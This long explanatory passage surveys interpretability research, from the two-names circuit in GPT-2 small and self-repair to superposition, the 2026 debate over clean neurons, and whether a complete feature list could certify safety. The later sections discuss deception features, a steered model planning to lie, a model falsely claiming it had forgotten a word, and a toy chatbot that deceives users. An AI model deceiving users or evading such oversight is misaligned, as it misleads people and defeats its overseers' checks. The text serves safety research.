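The next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, gets this right. The nodes in their circuit are whole attention heads, so it is coarser than the circuits in *Zoom In*, whose nodes are features.

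The model scores every possible next token, and the researchers measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 generated sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 35 to 1. The model gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

The researchers used path patching to find which heads mattered. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. They then reran the original sentence, replacing one head's output with its output from the altered sentence, but only along a chosen path, such as the direct path to the final scores. If the difference between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank sharply, the head had been carrying relevant information along that path. The researchers worked backwards from the output, looking at each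 stage for the heads that fed into the ones they had just found.

The mechanism comes out like this:

1. At the second "John", some heads register that the name has already occurred. A few of these are induction heads.
2. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads pick up that information and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

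Separate evidence supports each step. For instance, when the researchers fed names directly through the name movers' copying matrices, the name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. Unexpectedly, two other heads reliably make the correct name less likely, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. The induction heads, which usually predict that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before, instead signal where the first "John" was. So even a label that is correct for a component in one context can mislead about what it does in another.

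The circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. To test it, the researchers switched off every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that a name is present but not which name it is. They didn't set the outputs to zero because later layers may never normally receive that value. They left the MLPs running.

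If $F(M)$ is the average score difference for the whole model and $F(C)$ for the circuit alone, faithfulness is the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| = 0.46, \qquad \text{or } 13\% \text{ of } 3.56$$

The circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, but a simplified circuit with about half as many heads came closer to the model's performance, with a gap of only 0.1.

Wang and colleagues point out that a circuit can pass a faithfulness test while leaving out part of what the model uses for a task. If a model contains two separate mechanisms and either is sufficient, someone who finds only one will get a perfect score and miss the other. They therefore also ask for completeness, which means that for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the circuit without $K$ should perform about as well as the model without $K$.

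$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for all } K \subseteq C$$

Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. The full circuit did well on random subsets and on whole groups of heads, while the simplified one failed. But when they searched for bad cases, they found subsets whose removal left the circuit and the whole model up to 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original score difference. This 87% matters more for a safety argument than the earlier one, because it means that parts of the model outside the circuit can produce most of the score difference once certain heads are removed. The researchers mostly couldn't say what those subsets had in common.

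The circuit did lead to a successful prediction. It works by detecting repeated names, so repeating both names should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The paper acknowledges that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, and that the heads also behaved in ways on these sentences that its analysis didn't cover.

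They also looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again had most of the direct influence on the answer, but some of them attended to neither name, so the mechanism seems to be more complicated. One would hope for a closer match in the next model up in the same family, though the difference doesn't refute universality.

### When other heads take over

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the score difference by only 5%, a surprisingly small drop given that these heads write the answer. Other heads that had not previously copied the name began doing so, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name movers".

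Self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a removed part, complicates the main causal test in the field. For example, if an attention head adds 2.0 to the score of the right answer, and removing it causes a later head to increase its own contribution from 0 to 1.8, the score falls by only 0.2. The removed head's direct effect is 2.0 and its total effect is 0.2, and which one measures its importance depends on the question being asked.

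Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much every later layer contributed to the answer. In their examples, a single later attention layer contributed more, while some MLPs that had been lowering the answer's score lowered it less. Across most layers, a layer's direct effect on the answer was only weakly related to the total effect of replacing its output.

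Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads in several families of models, using ordinary text rather than a narrow task. Self-repair was also common in this setting. It was usually partial, varied a lot from prompt to prompt, and sometimes overshot, so that removing a helpful head left the model more confident in the answer. Part of the effect comes from the rescaling step that models apply before computing the final scores.

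Because of self-repair, an auditor who removes a suspicious component and sees no change in the model's behaviour can't rule out that the component was doing what they suspected. Removing a component that was responsible for some bad behaviour may also fail to stop that behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

Wang's team chose a task and looked for the heads that performed it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for graphing the steps that lead from any prompt to the model's next token. The graph's nodes are again features rather than whole heads.

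The features come from a transcoder, a second network that learns to imitate the output of the MLPs using a few active features at a time. Swapping it in for the MLPs gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The team had excluded easy tokens, which makes the test harder than it sounds.) For any particular prompt, they then add correction terms to make up the difference, and hold fixed which tokens the attention heads attend to. With these in place the output matches exactly, and the influence of a feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is simply its activation times a weight:

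$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $h_t$ is the input that determines whether $t$ becomes active. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had multiplied activations by rates of change in much the same way, and had to hope that the network was close to linear. Here the linearity is exact, because the researchers built the replacement so that it would be. The doubt has moved elsewhere, to whether the replacement gets its answer in the same way as the original. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The team prunes it to about a tenth of its nodes, at the cost of roughly 20% of the behaviour explained, and that still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. A person then groups related features by hand.

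*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. When asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin", and the graph contained a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check this route in the real model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, and the researchers found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt. In another case, the model wrote a line of verse ending in "rabbit", and features for that word were active before it began the line.

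These results are impressive for a model in commercial use and go far beyond explaining ten curve detectors. But the researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured a small fraction of the mechanism. They add that the method could very easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so failing to find a problem should be only slightly reassuring.

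Because the method holds attention fixed, it can trace the information a head moves but can't explain why the head attended where it did. This gap matters particularly in the circuit for the two names, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph for that sentence would show little about the step that decides the answer.

### Adding circuits up

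The hope for certification depends on a remark near the end of *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues conceded that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole model, but thought that with enough effort, people could break statements about the model down into statements about circuits. They noted that a claim about a small circuit's behaviour becomes a question of mathematical reasoning.

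One problem is the amount of work. The ten curve detectors are 0.1% of GoogLeNet's neurons. *Curve Detectors* reports that its authors planned to spend a week on them and spent months. If each group of ten took one team three months, the whole network would take 250 years, and GoogLeNet is tiny by current standards.

The months of work on the curve detectors somewhat overstate how much effort it took to understand them. The researchers say they understood the basics at first glance, and much of the later work went into methods that others can reuse. A glance may be enough for a scientist who wants to know roughly how a network processes images. Certifying that a network is safe requires the months of detailed study and more, because it means ruling out a rare second function, which the researchers did not quite exclude.

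Attribution graphs are much faster. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually get the overall picture in one or two hours, though Anthropic elsewhere says it takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At one or two hours each, a million prompts would still take 500 to 1,000 working years, not counting the three-quarters of cases that yield no satisfying insight. The tools are widely available, since Anthropic (2025) released a version for open-weight models.

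AI systems may well do most of this work, and probably should. Checking whether they do it properly is hard, because few circuits are known well enough to check their answers against. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the two-names task in GPT-2 small, partly so that its findings can be compared with the published circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 can recite this circuit down to individual heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. This makes the circuit a poor test of an AI agent's research ability, since an agent that appears to discover the heads might just be remembering them.

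Reducing the labour would leave a more basic difficulty, which is that a certificate has to hold for every input and none of these explanations is a claim about every input. An attribution graph describes one prompt. The 87% for the two-names circuit is an average over sentences from 15 templates, the kind of expected value over a distribution that Olah wanted to get beyond. A certificate would need a bound, valid for every input, on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. For GPT-2 small, the omitted parts include the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and Wang and colleagues didn't explain what they contribute.

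Ameisen and colleagues tried reading the replacement model's weights directly, without a particular prompt, an approach closer to what verification needs. This worked for the addition of small numbers, but the weights were generally harder to interpret than the graphs because many of them connect features that rarely affect each other in practice.

*Zoom In* had already described a related obstacle in GoogLeNet, where some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them the network uses.

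## Why neurons mix concepts, and whether a full list is possible

The neuron that responds to cats and cars is number 55 in a GoogLeNet layer called mixed4e. It became the field's standard example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The images that activate it most show cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these have something subtle in common. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they concluded that these share no feature.

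If two connected neurons of this kind have five meanings each, the one weight between them covers all 25 pairs of meanings. If each meaning had its own neuron, a person could read the weight for each pair separately and see, for example, that wheels count towards "car" and whiskers don't. But if one neuron responds to both wheels and whiskers, and its weight is 0.8 because wheels are good evidence for cars, then whiskers raise the later neuron just as much, and other neurons have to cancel that effect. To find out which pairs the network relies on, one has to know what those other neurons are doing at the time.

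Another observation in the same network suggested a reason for the mixing. GoogLeNet has a clean car detector in layer mixed4c, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car detector instead feeds into several neurons that seem to respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and thought it looked deliberate, in a sense, because the network already had a pure car neuron and then mixed it with other things. A layer of $n$ neurons can fit only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can use the whole pattern of activations to distinguish them.

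Polysemanticity is something people observe in neurons, and superposition is one explanation of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can have the first without the second. If two features are stored in two neurons but rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though each feature could have had its own neuron. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on that post imagines a neuron that tracks entropy, studied by someone who has never heard of entropy. The neuron becomes more active when a system warms up and also when two separate gases mix, so the observer calls it polysemantic.

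### Five features in two dimensions

To find out whether training really produces superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks on made-up data, so that they knew what the features were. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ features. A feature is zero with probability $S$ (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then restore it:

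$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and the same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the ReLU, the network gives each of the $m$ most important features its own dimension and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are common. As features become sparser, the network begins to store more of them than it has dimensions, starting with the less important ones. At first it stores them in opposite pairs, with one feature's direction exactly the negative of the other's. Two such features can share one dimension because the ReLU cuts off the negative reading that each produces in the other.

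With five features, two dimensions and each feature active 5% of the time, the trained directions formed a regular pentagon. An idealised version shows what this arrangement gains and what it loses. Place the five directions 72 degrees apart, give each a squared length of 1.447, and set every constant in $b$ to −0.447. When only feature $i$ is on, at full strength, the readout for feature $j$ is

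$$x'_j = \max\big(0,\; 1.447\cos\theta_{ij} - 0.447\big)$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them. For the feature itself this gives 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. For its neighbours, 72 degrees away, it gives 1.447 × 0.309 − 0.447 = 0, and for the other two it is negative, so the ReLU returns 0. The network therefore recovers one active feature exactly. When two are on, their contributions add up before the constant comes off.

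| Feature | Only 1 on | 1 and 2 on | 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbouring features come out too strong. Features 1 and 3 largely cancel each other, and what remains of their sum points exactly along feature 2, so the readout misses both features that are on and reports one that is off. (Even a single feature comes back exactly only at full strength. At half strength, the readout is 0.28.)

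Whether this arrangement works well depends on how often features are on together. If each of the five is on with probability $p$, two or more are on together in roughly $10p^2$ of cases when $p$ is small, because there are ten pairs. This happens on about 2.3% of inputs when $p$ is 5%, and on only 0.1% when $p$ is 1%. A network that gives two features a dimension each and drops the other three makes an error whenever any of those three is on, which is 14% of inputs when $p$ is 5%. If every feature is on half the time, two or more are on together in 81% of inputs, and the pentagon has a larger squared error than the network that stores only two.

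In larger versions of the model, features again settled into particular shapes. In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, so each gets two-fifths of a dimension. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that features clustered at two-fifths, a half, two-thirds and three-quarters of a dimension each, and that the network switched abruptly from one arrangement to another. The researchers suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model.

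"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a network with 40 neurons trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network could do this in superposition too. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for a few others. Such a neuron's strongest activations all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones come from a mixture, as researchers had reported in language models.

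The toy networks prove that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that GoogLeNet or a language model contains it, and the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. An assumption in the basic set-up matters especially for later work. The features are independent, so none is more closely related to one feature than to another. A network trained on such data has no related features to group, so it can only pack unrelated ones together.

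### The price of removing it

Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition. One is to train models that don't have it. In the toy network, this only takes a penalty $\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$ on the size of the hidden activations, which makes the network drop its less important features. The drawback is worse performance. Language models represent people who come up less than once in a million tokens, and a model that gave every such feature its own neuron would need many times more neurons to do as well.

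However, a mixture-of-experts model can have far more neurons without doing more computation, because it splits them into blocks and runs only a few blocks on each token. The paper predicted that such models would have less superposition. It also cited the abrupt switches in the toy networks as a reason for hope, since they suggest that there is a regime with no superposition.

One can instead leave the model as it is and look for the feature directions afterwards. Given a table $H$ of activations, with one row per input, the task is to find

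$$H \approx AB$$

where the rows of $B$ are the directions and $A$ is mostly zeros. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool. The model's performance doesn't suffer, but the researchers now have a hard search problem, and they don't know how many rows $B$ should have. Nor can they find a direction, remove it and go on to the next, as they could if all the directions were at right angles. In the pentagon, removing feature 1's direction also removes about two-thirds of the squared length of features 3 and 4, and squashes everything left onto a single line.

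A hybrid approach is to train a model with somewhat less superposition and then decode what remains. A small reduction should barely raise the model's loss, because training settles on roughly the amount of superposition that minimises the loss, and small changes near a minimum have little effect. Larger reductions make the model perform worse, and researchers still have to build a dictionary of features for the superposition that remains.

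### Whether better models are easier to read

Olah had hoped that the problem would shrink on its own. In the exchange that Hubinger wrote up in 2019, Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, and that somewhat better ones are harder because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use muddled ones instead. Models would then become easier to understand as they approached human ability and formed crisp concepts, and harder again beyond that point as their concepts became alien.

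None of the vision models that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested in 2023 was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, so they don't show the rise. GoogLeNet was already close to human accuracy on ImageNet, though, so the later models may be past the peak. The forecast could then still be right, but more capable vision models would not be expected to become easier to interpret.

Early results on language models looked worse. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that clean neurons seemed rare in them. For *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues had a person rate the neurons of a one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project the same year, a language model wrote explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and by the project's most generous measure about 1.7% were interpretable.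 Both models are far below human ability, so these results might only reflect the trough in Olah's curve. At the time, most of the field took them as a reason to stop interpreting individual neurons and start building dictionaries.

### A V shape shared by cats and cars

Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project, had also worked on *Zoom In* and led *Curve Detectors*. On 15 October 2026, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, he announced that he had changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field, himself included, misread its early evidence, and that most neurons can be understood without untangling anything first. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

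The essay describes how Cammarata looked again at the original images for neuron 4e:55, asked what one thing they might show, and saw a V. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it responds to foxes' faces but not to a dobermann's. Cammarata says GoogLeNet has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose or shape that cars, dogs and other objects share.

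The pool table and the dobermann are some evidence that he hasn't just invented a common feature after seeing the images, since nobody would have predicted either from "cats and cars", though such features are easy to invent. It is less clear how much of the neuron's behaviour the V explains. According to a 30 October revision of the essay, the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and the V is what they have in common. If a cat's face activates the neuron much more than a plain V drawn at the same size, "V shape" is only part of the label. Drawn Vs, like the drawn curves used on the curve detectors, would be a good test of this.

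Cammarata objects to this interpretation of the car circuit because, he says, nothing in the later layers uses the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to store the car. If so, the network isn't storing a car feature there, and the connections look like ordinary reuse of parts that cars and dogs share. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

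Cammarata's retraining experiment bears more directly on superposition. Almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer were easy to interpret, and the usual explanation was that the network had too few neurons to represent each concept separately. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture that help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in the small versions became coarser, with one neuron for all cars where a larger network has several for different kinds. If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

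If other groups can reproduce this, superposition looks like a poor explanation for the mess in GoogLeNet's last layer. The weak point is that the person proposing the hypothesis also judged what counts as "easily interpretable", and experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues showed that a picture can look meaningful without helping people much to understand how a neuron behaves. There is also contrary evidence. The curve detectors that researchers found in GoogLeNet in 2024 were spread over many neurons, so at least some of its features don't sit in single ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also finds that in AlexNet, an older vision model, the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most) give more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons.

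### Recursive generalization

As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". These meanings look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron, but someone who has followed it through training can see how one led to the other. He calls this recursive generalization, and traces the idea to a subsection of a 2021 article he co-wrote, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. When he retrained GoogLeNet's original architecture and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, they too seemed to develop related meanings.

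The two explanations differ on what we can infer when two concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, the network could have packed its features in many almost equally good ways, so we can infer almost nothing. Under recursive generalization, the concepts share a neuron because the network treated them as similar. Gong, Lai and colleagues provide some support for recursive generalization in *Signal in the Noise*. They found that polysemantic structure in language models isn't random and carries over between models with different architectures and training. But they also describe the associations as not fully intelligible, so a person may not be able to understand an association even if it isn't arbitrary.

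Some apparent mixtures also turn out to have a common element. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the debate, quotes the case of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that both contained words beginning with "pr".

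### Ninety per cent of what

From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is half a neuron. In many recent language models, each neuron multiplies two sums:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g^\top x)\cdot(u^\top x)$$

SiLU is a smoothed version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is either nearly closed or open. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron's activation can be either when the gate is open. The neuron can respond to different things with positive and negative activations, and Cammarata counts the two separately.

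The share depends on what "main" means. He says it changes with how far one goes into weak activations and with what one counts as a single thing. A "Titanic" neuron, for example, activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. A tool had listed unrelated functions for this neuron, but it only looked at the preceding text, so it missed that many of these activations came just before the word "boat". In the sets he has studied more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, though he notes that these samples are small. He advises against taking any single score too seriously, and says he included one because early readers wanted a number.

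The 90% figure can't be compared directly with the 1.7% from 2023, because the model, the unit and the criterion all changed. As Mowshowitz puts it, nobody observed a like-for-like jump from one to the other. The 90% figure counts poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that responds to Colorado when positive and to legal disclaimers when negative would count as two clean poles. If 90% of poles are clean and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons have both poles clean, and those neurons may still have two jobs each. The 2023 project scored how well a language model could predict a neuron's activations from a written explanation, which is a harder test to pass than having one recognisable main job.

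A fairer comparison would use the same model. The Hindustan Times article reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, sampled 500 of its 307,200 neurons at random, and now estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. The margin of error is around four percentage points. Because the 1.7% figure came from the same model, the whole difference comes from better tools and a different standard, and nobody has separated the two. The large increase does show that the 1.7% largely reflected the methods of 2023. The larger and more capable Qwen3-32B also comes out higher than GPT-2 XL, which fits Olah's forecast, but the unit changed between those figures too.

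Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture, and several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI staff, one of whom called it potentially a major moment in scientific history. Mowshowitz considers it solid work and an important update, but says it doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

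### Tests that followed

Goodfire published its technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. They start from what a neuron does and treat the texts that activate it as secondary. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later parts of the network used it. They then group activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

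AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested. A judge model given a description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is easy because a description that is much too broad would mostly pass it. If few random passages mention any state, "American states" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Predicting the neuron's activation on each token is harder. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, counting only strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the neurons' strongest activations.

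Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also look at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, so the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts only when judged by its inputs. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Together with the Goodfire results, this makes it likely that earlier methods overestimated how mixed neurons are, partly because they relied so heavily on inputs.

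Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in Qwen's chosen experts on each token raises the model's loss by only 2.9%. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grow, but the number needed for each token rises about twentyfold, from 14,000 to 286,000, because the larger models have many more neurons. At one second per neuron, a person would need about 80 hours to read what the largest model does on a single token. inneratom-ai also note that Goodfire left the always-active part of Qwen out of its count. When that part is included and all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them rather than 7.8%. inneratom-ai plan to test the claim about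 90% of poles but have not yet done so.

So Olah's forecast may be right for single neurons but not much help for whole models. Cammarata expects size to matter less than it seems, because larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, and because each explained neuron constrains the explanations of its neighbours, as in a crossword. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to extract one fuzzy concept, such as deception, from it. This depends on AI agents doing most of the interpretation, and he calls the most optimistic version of the idea highly speculative.

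### Neurons as the list

If the neurons themselves are the units of meaning, one difficulty with making a complete list of features disappears. Elhage and colleagues had already noted that in a network without superposition, one can list the features by listing the neurons. The length of the list is then known in advance, so researchers can tell whether anything is missing.

The entries still have to be right, and even a small failure rate would leave many gaps in the list. By inneratom-ai's figures, the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles. If 2–4% of the poles were not understood, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, roughly 50,000 to 100,000 entries would be blank. Weak activations are another gap. Removing them raises the loss by 2.9% on average, but they could still matter a great deal on a rare input.

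The results also depend on the text the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). A safety claim is most likely to fail on these inputs, and a neuron with one clear meaning on ordinary text may not keep that meaning on them.

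Even if each neuron responds to only one feature, superposition may persist between the layers. In a transformer, the neurons read from and write to each token's vector, which has only a few thousand numbers. A million neurons can't each have a direction at right angles to all the others, so their outputs must overlap, much as in the pentagon. Later neurons may filter out the interference well enough on ordinary text, but when an unusual combination of features is active, a later neuron might respond to something that no earlier neuron detected.

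Nanda's worry about completeness also applies to combinations of neurons. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. Both neurons' labels could be perfectly accurate without revealing the plan. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token form about 41 billion pairs.

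## From a complete list of features to a claim about safety

A list of features describes a model's parts, while a safety claim is about what the model will do. Researchers therefore need an argument that leads from one to the other. Elhage and colleagues sketched one in a few sentences of their 2022 work on superposition. Written out as steps, it goes like this:

1. Everything the model does comes from its features and the circuits that connect them.
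2. Researchers can list all the features.
3. They can understand each feature and the circuits it takes part in.
4. They can therefore check a statement against every item on the list, and a statement that holds for all of them limits what the model can do on any input.

With a complete list of features, an examiner could try to verify safety by checking every feature instead of every input. There are far too many prompts to try, but someone might manage to read all of a finite list of features. A complete list would also help with what Elhage and colleagues call "unknown unknowns", because an examiner reading it would come across any dangerous mechanism that nobody had thought to test for.

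Elhage and colleagues thought this was the most promising path they could see, but added that every way of getting a complete list of features looked very difficult for a modern language model. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative, and treated it as a guiding goal for research that had a significant chance of not working.

### Why "there is no deception feature" won't do

The simplest safety claim would be that the list contains no feature for deception. Elhage and colleagues rejected this claim in a footnote, because a model that represents the world has to represent the unpleasant things in it. A model can't follow the plot of *Othello* or warn somebody about a scam without some representation of deceit.

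Anthropic's researchers later found such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) describes features for secrecy, biding one's time and treacherous turns. The texts that most strongly activate the treacherous-turn feature include complaints about companies that break their promises after a takeover. When the researchers held the secrecy feature at five times its highest normal value, the model planned in its private notes to lie to the user. This shows that the feature can influence behaviour, but not that it does so in normal use. The researchers write that the mere existence of these features shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous models are.

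Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested a subtler claim, that no deception feature takes part in circuits X, Y and Z. Deception features could then feed the circuits that follow a plot, but not those that determine what the model tells its user. The latter are hard to identify, because a model writing lines for a con man needs its deception features to affect its output, and those lines come out through the same final layers as its answers to factual questions. The examiner would have to distinguish lying on behalf of a character from lying to the user, which is the same difficulty that the word "deliberately" raised earlier.

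Features relevant to deception may also be labeled as something else. In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. The active feature they noticed just before the answer represented internal conflict, not deceit. When they increased the feature's activation, the model repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget things.

### Two harmless features

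Suppose a chatbot has a feature $u$ that is active when the user has no means of checking an answer. The model uses it to decide when to cite sources. Another feature, $t$, is active when the truth will disappoint the user, and the model uses it to soften its tone. Both run from 0 to 1, and both also feed a score $s$. If $s$ is positive, the model gives a pleasing falsehood instead of the true answer. Here are two versions of the chatbot that differ only in one constant:

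| $u$ | $t$ | Chatbot A: $s = u + t - 1.5$ | Chatbot B: $s = u + t - 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | **0.5** | −0.5 |

Chatbot A lies when the truth is unwelcome and the user can't check, while chatbot B never lies. Both have the same features with the same correct labels, so the list doesn't distinguish them. Switching on one feature at a time doesn't distinguish them either. Chatbot A has no deception feature, so the subtler claim that no deception feature takes part in any of its circuits is trivially true, even though the chatbot lies.

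Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version for AI agents: two agents that can't reach a forbidden result separately may reach it once they pool their abilities. Spera acknowledges that the observation is old, since computer security has dealt for decades with attackers who combine harmless permissions. Of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks of tool use, 42.6% contained a step that needed several abilities at once, which suggests that such combinations are common. However, those were abilities of software tools rather than features of a network, and needing two tools together is usually harmless.

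An examiner who has the weights as well as the list can calculate the highest score each chatbot can reach. Chatbot A's is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is positive, so it fails the check. Chatbot B's is −0.5, so it passes. If thirty features fed the score, the examiner would add up thirty numbers instead of trying about a billion combinations of on and off.

This shortcut assumes that $u$ and $t$ can be active together. If something earlier in chatbot A always prevented this, the chatbot would be safe but would still fail the check. To rule out such false alarms, the examiner would have to understand the earlier layers as well or use much more computation.

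### What "all the features" refers to

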